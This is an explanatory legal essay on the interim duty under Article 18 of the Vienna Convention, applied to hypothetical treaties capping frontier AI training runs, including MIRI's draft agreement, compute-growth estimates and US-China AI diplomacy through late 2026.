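# Restraint Owed by States Between Signing an AI Treaty and Its Entry into Force

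## Signature, ratification and the limits an AI treaty might set

States usually sign a treaty some time before it binds them. In between, governments seek approval at home, file formal papers and wait for other governments to do the same, which can take months or years. The treaty's own rules have no legal effect until it enters into force, but international law imposes one general duty on states that have signed, which is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose (its essential aims, as distinct from its individual rules). This duty is in Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the common rules for how states make, interpret and end treaties.

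The duty matters for artificial intelligence because researchers have begun to draft treaties that would limit the most advanced, or "frontier", systems. Developers train such a system by running an enormous computation on specialized chips, often for weeks, to adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters). A treaty could cap the size of these training runs or the number of chips that anyone may gather in one place without supervision. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. Governments would probably sign one well before it took effect, and their companies would have strong commercial reasons to keep training in the meantime. The ordinary law of treaties would determine whether signature alone obliged a government to restrain them.

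### From signature to entry into force

Once negotiators have settled a text, representatives of each state sign it. Where the treaty requires ratification, signing commits a government to little and does not express consent to be bound. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps the official originals of several nuclear treaties, explains in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* that such a signature authenticates the text and shows a state's willingness "to continue the treaty-making process".

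By ratifying a treaty, a state consents to be bound by it. Under the Vienna Convention, ratification is an act between states, in which a government hands over a formal document to tell the others that it accepts the treaty. People often use the word for a vote in a national legislature. In the United States, however, the president ratifies the treaty, after two thirds of the senators present have agreed.

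Entry into force comes last, on the date or under the condition the treaty sets. A ratifying state becomes a party only at that point, and it then has a legal duty to perform the treaty in good faith. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and use of chemical arms, went through the stages in this order.

| Date | Event | Position of a state |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 1993 | The convention opens for signature | A state that signs becomes a signatory. It has the interim duty, and the ban does not yet apply to it |
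| 1993 to 1996 | Governments ratify one at a time | A state that ratifies has consented to be bound, but there is no treaty in force for it to obey |
| October 31, 1996 | Hungary deposits the sixty-fifth ratification | A 180-day countdown written into the convention begins |
| April 29, 1997 | Entry into force | States that have ratified become parties, and the ban binds them |

The gap between signature and entry into force can end at different times for different countries, because a state that ratifies late becomes a party only when its own consent takes effect. A treaty could therefore bind China and forty other countries while the United States was still only a signatory, waiting for Senate approval. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not normally apply to acts completed before it entered into force for the state concerned. If a company started and finished a giant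 training run during the gap, its government would not have breached the treaty itself. Any legal objection would have to rest on Article 18 or on a promise the states had made separately.

Governments can avoid the gap between signature and ratification by letting signature alone express their consent to be bound. Article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agreed to it. The major arms control treaties have generally required ratification instead.

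### What Article 18 requires

Article 18 obliges a state to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty". It applies in two situations, each worded differently.

Paragraph (a) covers a state that has signed subject to ratification. Its duty lasts "until it shall have made its intention clear not to become a party". The text does not require the state to announce this in a particular form, give notice or provide reasons, so a government that changes its mind can do so by letter.

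Paragraph (b) covers a state that has consented to be bound, normally by ratifying, before the treaty is in force. The duty then lasts until the treaty enters into force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed", but the article does not specify how long a delay must be to count as undue.

Suppose the United States and China both sign an AI treaty, and China ratifies three months later while the American ratification stalls. China now falls under paragraph (b) and the United States under paragraph (a). The United States can end its duty by declaring that it will not join. Paragraph (b) gives China no such option, so China would have to argue that the wait had become excessive. On the bare text, the state that ratifies first takes on the firmer duty, which gives wary rivals a reason to ratify on the same day. The United States and Russia did something close to this with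 New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which entered into force when they exchanged ratification documents on February 5, 2011.

Neither paragraph of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty's rules binding before the treaty enters into force. Until then, a state that has signed a treaty capping training runs does not have to comply with the cap, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the cap's purpose. This standard is looser than the cap itself and harder to apply to any particular run.

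### A worked example: the MIRI draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely, through a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. The proposal is maximal, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. But it puts numbers and deadlines into treaty language, so the law can be applied to specific terms.

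The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are the individual calculations that a chip performs. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion of them. Computing capacity, the speed at which chips get through such operations, appears in the draft as multiples of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The main limits are these:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
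- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing model, a category that takes in every model created before the agreement enters into force.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it beforehand, with the code and the data. Inspectors from the United States and from China, present at the site, must each approve it in writing.
- Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must sit in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
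- Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of them.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is below what leading developers were already using when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by the middle of 2025. They defend the low figure as a cushion, because better methods keep getting more out of each unit of computation. They also point to older treaties that set limits beneath existing levels, such as the 1922 naval treaty, which led to dozens of warships being scrapped. Between signature and entry into force, a signatory's companies would therefore have to give up their ordinary business, or else carry on with it for months after their government had signed a text calling it too dangerous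 to permit.

The cluster limit is based on how long a forbidden run would take. At a realistic but optimistic rate of use, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24, so an undeclared cluster just under the limit is of little use for such a run. A thousand H100s need 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a hundred thousand need less than three hours.

The 120-day deadline looks tight for small clusters. The paper estimates that authorities would register clusters of 10,000 or more H100s on the first day and clusters of 100 by about day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. The ban on large training runs has no grace period, so each party would have to stop them at entry into force, some months before it could see a complete register of the other side's chips.

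#### The missing final clauses

Diplomats use the term "final clauses" for the provisions at the end of a treaty, such as those on signature, ratification and entry into force. The United Nations publishes a handbook on how to write them. The last of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles covers duration and withdrawal, but none covers signature, ratification or entry into force. The draft therefore doesn't specify when it would enter into force, although three articles count from that date: the definition of further training, the 120-day deadline, and a rule calling a review conference after three years.

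An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same gap. It appears on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It spreads power more widely, with a vote for every party and a council of fifteen, but its articles also end at withdrawal. Its writers describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and expect specialists to rewrite it. The omission is forgivable in an illustration, but it still has legal effects, because the Vienna Convention supplies default rules wherever a treaty has no provision of its own.

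Under Article 24, a treaty that doesn't set its own rule for entry into force takes effect once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. If the United States and China negotiated the MIRI text alone, two ratifications would be enough. If they invited forty other governments to negotiate it with them, any one of the forty could keep it out of force indefinitely by doing nothing. Whether ratification was needed would depend on what the negotiators had agreed or on the terms in which each representative signed. The draft contains no commitments for the period before entry into force and no clause applying any of it provisionally, so Article 18 would be the only law governing that period.

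In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch stages leading up to the agreement in which the United States and China notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential information about data centers. They also urge governments to start locating chip clusters before the agreement enters into force. These are policy suggestions, which signatories would have no obligation to follow.

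Other proposals are less strict. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a treaty in 2025 that would require outside audits of AI development above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks looked unacceptable. A large training run that passed its audit would be lawful under this treaty. A company that trained a model of the same size between signature and entry into force would therefore have avoided an audit, whereas under the MIRI text it would have done something the treaty is meant to prevent.

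### How much can change during the gap

New START took about 10 months to go from signature to entry into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which restricts nuclear weapons to five recognized powers, took about 20 months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 51. Treaties with few negotiators can also be slow. Washington and Moscow signed START I in 1991, but it entered into force only in 1994, partly because the Soviet Union dissolved in between. The Vienna Convention itself took more than ten years to enter into force.

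AI hardware might change drastically in 20 months, while warhead stockpiles usually do not. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over a gap of *m* months, that rate multiplies quarterly additions by 2.5^(*m*/12). Epoch AI has also found that the record capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of algorithmic improvement in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. The table applies all three rates to the three treaties.

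| Treaty | Signature to entry into force | Gap | Chip capacity added per quarter | Largest data center | Capability obtained per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | April 2010 to February 2011 | 10 months | 2 times | 3 times | 2.5 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 to March 1970 | 20 months | 5 times | 7 times | 6 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 to April 1997 | 51 months | 49 times | 156 times | 107 times |

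The bottom row simply extends a trend of two or three years across more than four, so it should not be read as a forecast. Growth has already slowed from the roughly sixfold annual rate that Epoch AI reported for 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing, though the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. If growth dropped to 1.5-fold a year, quarterly additions over a 51-month gap would rise less than sixfold.

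Chip sales are also only a rough measure of training. Chips are used to answer users' questions as well as to train new models, and the leading laboratories do not control most of them, as Epoch AI points out in an analysis of who uses the world's AI compute. But according to the same analysis, OpenAI's computing power is growing about fourfold a year, faster than the industry's, so industry-wide sales may understate growth at the few companies a treaty would target.

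A developer who wanted to use the gap between signature and entry into force would hardly need new chips. Colossus 1, a data center belonging to SpaceXAI, reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. At the rate of use that Scher and colleagues assume, a site of that size running for ten months performs about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,600 times the MIRI cap. No company would devote an entire site to one uninterrupted run for that long, so the figure is an upper limit, but even one percent of it is 26 times the cap. For a treaty with a threshold this low, the growth rates matter less than the existing hardware, which is already enough for many forbidden runs.

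The last column of the table is relevant to the cap itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable, "potentially much more", when their agreement takes effect than when they wrote it. If the historical trend continues, after a gap of 20 months a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP at signature, which is slightly more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. Their draft would create a technical body that could lower the threshold, and would restrict research into better training methods. Both measures would begin only at entry into force, so throughout the gap increasingly capable models would fit under the cap and nobody would have the power to lower it.

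*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's data on how quickly large data centers can be built. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data center, which would use about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is planned to take 12 months to build. The fastest completed build of any frontier facility took around 4 months. New START entered into force ten months after it was signed, so a developer working at the record pace could have broken ground after the signing and had the site running about six months before the treaty took effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to enter into force, which would have been long enough to build the gigawatt site at the planned pace.

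Finke collected these figures to work out how much warning a state should give before it withdraws from an AI agreement. He settles on four months, so that the remaining members have time to respond if an outsider starts to build. The same reasoning applies between signature and entry into force, when each signatory has to worry that the other is building while it waits. Finke also assumes, from existing trends, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, and China kept progressing at its present pace, an American government that paused its companies' development for ten months while China did not could lose its whole lead before the treaty bound either country. That government would want to know exactly what restraint China owed during those months.

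### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not begun to negotiate limits on it. Around a meeting on September 20, 2026 between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, the two sides agreed to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The presidents' summit in Washington a few days later ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). A Reuters report excerpted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) put the next round of the dialogue in November. President Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails at that stage,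 judging by the headline of *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

Trump's tone had changed by November, when he met President Xi again in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 article *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained any such agreement. On November 23, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held an online discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), which was still about the dialogue and the emergency channel.

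Scher and colleagues sketch a path that offers a rough scale for judging how far along this is. Joint declarations and secure lines of communication belong to the first two stages, talks on a training ban to the third, and a formal agreement to the fourth. The two governments are somewhere in the first two stages and have no treaty text to sign.

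## Which AI agreements would create the duty, and for which states

Nothing the United States and China have announced so far triggers the interim duty, which begins only once a state has signed a settled text or consented to be bound by it. In 1966 the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Vienna Convention, proposed extending the duty to states that had agreed to negotiate, for as long as the talks lasted. Governments removed that clause at the Vienna conference. Two countries can therefore negotiate a training cap for years without Article 18 applying to either of them.

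### Four forms of agreement

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation", so a memorandum or a set of letters can qualify, and a document with a formal title may not. The interim duty depends on whether the governments meant to create legal obligations and whether they left a further step, such as ratification, before those obligations begin.

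| Form | When it binds | Interim duty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed subject to ratification | At entry into force, for states that have ratified | Yes, from signature | New START, 2010 |
| Treaty binding on signature | At once, unless it sets a later date | None, or only until the later date | US-Soviet agreement on notifying missile launches, 1988 |
| Exchange of instruments | Usually when the second government replies | None, unless the letters require later approval | US-British letters limiting warships on the Great Lakes, 1817 |
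| Political declaration | Never, as a matter of law | None | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, 2023 |

The duty applies mainly to states that sign subject to ratification. Such a state can still refuse to ratify, but the other signatories have begun to rely on the treaty, and Article 18 bars each signatory from defeating its object and purpose in the meantime.

When states consent to be bound by signature alone, the treaty usually takes effect at once, so there is no interim period for the duty to cover. The 1988 US-Soviet agreement requiring at least 24 hours' notice before a long-range missile launch took effect the day it was signed. The system for reporting AI incidents that American and Chinese officials have discussed could do the same. If the two countries instead made the agreement binding on signature but set it to take effect 90 days later, both would have the interim duty for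 those 90 days under Article 18(b).

In an exchange of instruments, one government sends a letter setting out terms and the other replies that it accepts. Article 18 expressly mentions this form. If the letters are subject to ratification or other later approval, the two governments are in the same position as signatories. Otherwise, the reply normally completes the treaty and brings it into force.

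A political declaration contains promises that governments do not intend to be legally binding. Both China and the United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized the risks of frontier AI and promised cooperation. A government that ignored it would lose trust and reputation but would not breach the duty, which protects the object and purpose of a treaty, because the declaration is not a treaty.

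### A US-China joint statement

American and Chinese leaders have mostly dealt with AI in conversation, and each side has then published its own account. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, and the White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The November understanding about keeping humans in military decisions became public when Treasury Secretary Bessent described it on CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). International law occasionally gives effect to a spoken promise, but the Vienna Convention covers only written agreements. A spoken promise also doesn't await ratification, so there is no period between signing and entry into force for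 the duty to cover.

People use the word "agreement" loosely in AI diplomacy. Scher and colleagues, for example, write of a 2024 US-China "agreement" restricting AI control over nuclear weapons, but it was not a treaty. It consisted of similar sentences in the two governments' accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima.

A written joint statement by the two presidents, promising that neither country would permit a training run above 10^26 FLOP, would be a closer case. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has considered similar informal documents twice. In 1978 it held that a press communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers did not commit their countries to bring a dispute to the court, though it accepted that a communiqué could in principle be a treaty. In 1994 it held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign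 ministers of Bahrain and Qatar were a treaty, because they listed commitments that the two governments had accepted. Bahrain's minister protested that he had never meant to sign a treaty, but the court relied on the text he had signed.

A precise numerical limit would not by itself show that an AI agreement is legally binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped the country's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, yet the State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. US guidance tells officials drafting nonbinding documents to avoid "shall" and "agree" and to write "should" or "intend to" instead. The political setting would also matter. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (November 19, 2026) reported positions that make it hard to believe the United States intends to accept legal limits.

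A joint statement is therefore most likely a political commitment. Even if a court found that it was a treaty, the interim duty would probably not apply, because such statements seldom require ratification and the promise would bind from the day the presidents issued it. Article 18 would apply only if the statement made the promise subject to later approval.

### A US executive agreement

In US constitutional law, an "executive agreement" is an international agreement that the president concludes without the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Other countries regard it as a treaty like any other, and the interim duty depends on whether the agreement needs a further step after signature.

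The Paris Agreement on climate change shows that an executive agreement can leave a gap between signing and entry into force. The United States signed it on April 22, 2016. President Obama accepted it on his own authority, without a Senate vote, on September 3, and it entered into force on November 4. The United States came under paragraph (a) of Article 18 for a little over four months, then under paragraph (b) for the next two. An AI agreement on the same model would create the interim duty, while one that took effect on signature would not.

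A president might not be allowed to use this route for a strict cap on training. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the government from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments, except by treaty or with authority from Congress. It is unsettled whether a commercial language model counts as an armament, but a president who defended the cap as a matter of national survival would find it harder to argue that the statute did not apply.

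### "Does not" and "shall not" in the MIRI draft

Governments argue over verbs because the verb can decide whether a sentence creates an obligation. In the last hours of the Paris negotiations in 2015, American officials discovered that a clause on rich countries' emissions targets said "shall" where they had expected "should". They would not accept the text until the organizers changed the word.

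The central promise in Article I of the MIRI draft is that each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence. The earlier version, on the companion website for the book If Anyone Builds It, uses the conventional "shall not" in its *Article I*. That version is called a treaty, whereas the MIRI draft is called an agreement. A skeptical government lawyer could argue that the later text had been softened into a description of how well-behaved states act.

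The rest of the draft, however, shows that Scher and colleagues plainly meant the agreement to be binding, and the present tense looks like a choice of style. Article I itself commits each party to carry out "all other obligations" in the text. Under Article IV each party "agrees to ban" large training runs and "shall report" medium-sized ones. A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while inspectors make sure that it can no longer build dangerous systems, which would be a strange condition in a political pledge. The draft also sets out a procedure for finding violations and authorizes sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes Article I as a prohibition and says that other articles "oblige" states to act.

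Restoring "shall" would still be worthwhile. A tribunal looking for the agreement's object and purpose would start with the preamble and Article I, headed "Primary Purpose". If a signatory could argue that Article I was only an aspiration, it could also argue that the interim duty had little to protect.

MIRI also uses "signatories" loosely in the summary, where a treaty lawyer would write "parties". If the final text required ratification, a state that had only signed would have the interim duty but none of the obligations the summary lists. If both governments instead agreed to be bound by signature alone, the agreement would enter into force between them at once, and the 120-day deadline for declaring chip clusters would begin.

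### Which leading AI states have the duty

The Vienna Convention is itself a treaty, and four of the eight states below are not parties to it. One of them, the United States, signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it.

| State | Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | Council of Europe AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| China | Joined in 1997 | Has not signed |
| United States | Signed in 1970, has not ratified | Signed in September 2024 |
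| United Kingdom | Ratified in 1971 | Signed in September 2024 |
| France | Has not signed | Has not signed itself, but the EU has ratified |
| India | Has not signed | Has not signed |
| Japan | Joined in 1981 | Signed in February 2025 |
| South Korea | Ratified in 1977 | Has not signed |
| United Arab Emirates | Has not joined | Has not signed |

Membership in the 1969 Vienna Convention matters less than the table suggests, because most lawyers regard the interim duty as customary international law. Customary rules bind states generally because states follow them believing they must. *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (Rydberg, 2024) exempts only persistent objectors, the states that openly rejected the rule while it was forming, and cites authorities going back to a 1953 report for the International Law Commission. In 1997, a European Union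 court applied the rule against the EU itself, which cannot join the convention because only states can.

The United States has accepted much the same position. The State Department says it considers many of the Vienna Convention's provisions customary law, and when the Nixon administration sent the convention to the Senate in 1971, it described the rule in Article 18 as widely recognized. In 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the United Nations that the United States would not join the International Criminal Court and so had no legal obligations from its earlier signature. The letter would have served little purpose if signing had created no obligations. Custom would also govern both sides of a treaty between the United States and China, because only China is a party to the Vienna Convention, which does not apply as a treaty between a party and a non-party.

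The duty does not bind states that have not signed. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, and the same is true of the interim duty. If the United States and China signed a cap on training runs and the United Arab Emirates did not, the Emirati government could approve a run of any size without breaching Article 18, even if it had voted for the text at a conference. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

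Under the MIRI draft, parties would deny large AI chip clusters to countries outside the agreement and could act against anyone trying to build superintelligence. These provisions might put heavy pressure on a non-signatory once the agreement was in force, but they would not give it a treaty obligation. Signatories could not rely on them before the agreement entered into force.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments, including China's, would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the approach used for Taiwan and nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Negotiators would need a similar arrangement ready on the day of signature, or the interim duty would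 not cover the most important link in the chip supply chain.

### The Council of Europe convention

One AI treaty has been signed but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its framework convention on AI for signature on September 5, 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel. Only the EU has ratified it, on May 15, 2026. Until the convention enters into force, only the Council's members, the EU and the outside countries that helped negotiate the text can sign it. China, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates therefore cannot sign yet.

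The Council of Europe's AI convention has no parties yet in the Vienna Convention's sense because it is not in force, although the Council's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU its "first Party". Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and it enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed, including three from member states. If all four came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on April 1, 2027. The gap between signing and entry into force has already lasted 27 months, longer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's.

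As a signatory, the United States has the interim duty under paragraph (a) unless it has made clear it will not join. The Dutch Treaty Database records declarations by the EU, Norway and Ukraine but none by the United States. Paragraph (a) sets no time limit, and American signatures can stand for decades without ratification. Rydberg notes that the United States signed the main UN covenant on economic and social rights in 1977 and has yet to ratify it.

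The duty requires very little here, because the convention's aims have almost nothing to do with the scale of AI development. Its purpose, stated in Article 1, is to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must provide for transparency, risk assessments and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, among other things. The convention sets no training threshold or limit on chips. It also largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, which includes most frontier training runs, and it does not cover national defense.

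The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but it lets each party choose how to deal with other private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, while the EU will rely on its own AI Act. That act sets a compute threshold, placing extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US signature on the convention does not make this EU threshold part of US law.

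The United States would therefore not breach its interim duty merely because an American company trained the largest model in history or published its parameters for anyone to download. A plausible breach would have to attack what the convention protects, such as a federal program that used AI to strip large numbers of citizens of the vote and denied them any means of appeal. Such a program would violate existing human rights obligations anyway, so the signature adds little even in that case.

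## Which training runs, compute buildups and model releases would defeat a signed treaty

A treaty that limited frontier AI directly would restrain its signatories more than the Council of Europe's convention does. How much more depends on the meaning of "defeat" in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which forbids acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The Vienna Convention does not define the word or use it elsewhere. *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* (Gragl and Fitzmaurice, 2019) calls the duty relatively vague and notes that the article does not determine when a state breaches it.

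No court has applied Article 18 to a training run. The scholars who have tried to define "defeat" were writing about territory, weapons, trade and human rights, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from their work.

### What "defeat" could mean

The oldest examples concern land. In a 1953 report to the International Law Commission, Hersch Lauterpacht imagined a state that signs a treaty ceding territory and, before ratifying, disposes of all the public property there that the new owner would have received. A research group at Harvard had offered similar cases in 1935. In one, a state promises not to fortify a place on its frontier, then builds a fort there before ratifying. In another, a state promises land to one country and gives part of it to a different one. These examples, which Rydberg collects, suggest a narrow test under which conduct defeats a treaty if it makes later performance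 impossible or pointless.

Rydberg sets a high threshold for defeating a treaty. She stresses that "defeat" is a strong word and holds that a signatory does not have to comply with the treaty's substantive provisions before it enters into force.

Rydberg's standard is somewhat easier to meet than making the treaty's purpose impossible to achieve, though. She thinks the United States breached Article 18 while it was a signatory to the statute of the International Criminal Court, because it sought agreements in which other countries promised never to hand Americans over to the court. The court could still have tried everyone else, but she argues that the agreements thwarted it in its principal tasks.

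The narrow test works well for a bargain in which one state owes another a particular thing, but badly for treaties that lay down general rules, according to Jan Klabbers in *How to defeat a treaty's object and purpose pending entry into force* (2001). He imagines a state that signs a disarmament treaty, plans to ratify it as soon as possible, and meanwhile keeps buying the weapons the treaty will ban. He concludes that the state has done nothing unlawful on an ordinary reading of Article 18, because its purchases don't make the treaty pointless and, if anything, show why it is needed. Angola raised much the same problem when it kept using landmines after signing the convention against them.

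Klabbers proposes asking instead whether a state's conduct shows a "manifest intent" to undermine the treaty. He regards this test as relatively objective because it avoids asking what the state's leaders privately wanted. Gragl and Fitzmaurice reject another solution to the problem he raises, confining Article 18 to bargains between two states, because they think it contradicts what the drafters intended.

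In a 2005 article on arms control, A. Michie made the much broader claim that the interim duty required signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention "actually to observe most of the basic prohibitions" (quoted in Rydberg), including those on developing, producing and using chemical weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers took a similar position on the test-ban treaty in 2016, declaring that any nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

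Michie's approach is persuasive when a treaty's main prohibition is nearly the same as its purpose, as in a ban on nuclear tests. Rydberg warns against equating the two in general, although she accepts that breaking a core provision can be serious enough to defeat a treaty's purpose. A practical objection to Michie's approach is that if signature alone brought a training cap into effect, ratification would add little except inspections, and legislators could reasonably question the purpose of their vote.

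Jonas and Saunders, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty* (2010), start from that vote and understand the duty as a way to preserve the situation at signature while legislatures review the treaty. On this view, a signatory could carry on much as before but should not transform the situation its own and other legislatures have been asked to judge.

Rydberg's high threshold is the safest starting point for AI because it stays closest to the text. The manifest intent test then helps with borderline cases, where the same data center or chip shipment could be ordinary business or an attempt to defeat the treaty.

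### Three treaties with different purposes

Two AI treaties could use the same unit of measurement and still protect quite different things.

The preamble to the MIRI draft affirms the need to stop "the creation and deployment of artificial superintelligence under present conditions", and the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP is only a means to that end. A signatory could exceed the cap many times without defeating the treaty's purpose, provided that nobody came near superintelligence as a result. The preamble also recognizes that the agreement's stability depends on verification, so conduct that wrecks verification also comes close to defeating the purpose.

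Klabbers' puzzle about general rules is less of a problem for an AI treaty. If a country lays mines after signing a mine ban, the treaty can still prevent many others from being laid. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a threat that already exists, while their agreement is meant to prevent one from arising. If a signatory built superintelligence before the agreement entered into force, the agreement could no longer serve that purpose.

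A cap set just above today's largest runs would preserve a limit that no developer has yet exceeded. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^27 FLOP and governments signed a limit of 2 × 10^27. They would have accepted every existing model and agreed that no future run would exceed the limit. A single run above that limit would matter more than one above the MIRI cap, which developers had already exceeded dozens of times before anyone proposed it.

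The purpose of a reporting treaty would be to make states share information. It might make binding the advance notices and confidential exchanges that Scher and colleagues suggest as steps toward their full agreement. A training run of any size is compatible with this purpose, and once the treaty was in force, a government could start the largest run in history the day after giving notice.

As that last example suggests, Article 18 can hardly forbid states from doing before the treaty enters into force what the treaty would allow afterwards.

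### Training runs

Suppose that the United States and China have signed the MIRI draft subject to ratification, and that one of the two governments carries out the run itself. (If a private company does so on its own initiative, there is a further question about whether the government had to stop it.)

#### One more run above the threshold

A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be twice the cap but would probably not breach the interim duty. Many existing models also exceed the cap, and the draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using them and restricts only further training. Because the agreement is designed to work while those models remain in use, one more would hardly defeat it.

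Before the agreement enters into force, the lack of authorization for a training run is not evidence of a government's intent, because only the coalition's technical body can authorize a run and that body will not yet exist. A rival government might still cite Article II of the draft as proof of manifest intent, since it provides that unauthorized development in breach of the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

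Under Michie's approach, by contrast, training runs above 10^24 FLOP would defeat the treaty, because the ban on them is one of its basic prohibitions. The interim duty would then require an immediate halt by every leading developer, which is hard to reconcile with Rydberg's point that signatories do not yet have to comply with the substantive rules.

#### A run ten times larger than any before

If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, better methods take about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3) to deliver the same gain as a tenfold increase in training computation. A state that made such an increase between signing and entry into force would therefore be about two years ahead of where better methods alone would have put it.

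Whether a training run would defeat the purpose of the MIRI agreement depends on how close the resulting model came to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. Article 18 refers to acts that "would" defeat a treaty's purpose. A run that experts gave a two percent chance of causing disaster would most likely leave the purpose intact, so on a literal reading Article 18 doesn't cover it.

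The other side can reasonably reply that if the treaty's purpose is to keep a risk low, a government can defeat it by taking a large gamble, even if the gamble turns out well. The draft's language supports this argument. Its preamble refers to reducing the chance of human extinction, and its definition of dangerous AI activities covers those that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence. But the argument would also let a government accuse its rival of a breach based on a guess. The size of a training run alone would probably not be enough to show a breach. A tenfold run would look much worse if the developer's own tests had already shown that smaller models were approaching the danger.

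The case for a breach is stronger under the cap of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A training run ten times the previous record would use 10^28 FLOP, five times the limit. A state that completed this run before ratification could obey the cap from the day it took effect and still keep a model that its treaty partner could never lawfully match by the same means. In Jonas and Saunders' terms, the other country's legislature would be reviewing a different bargain from the one its government signed.

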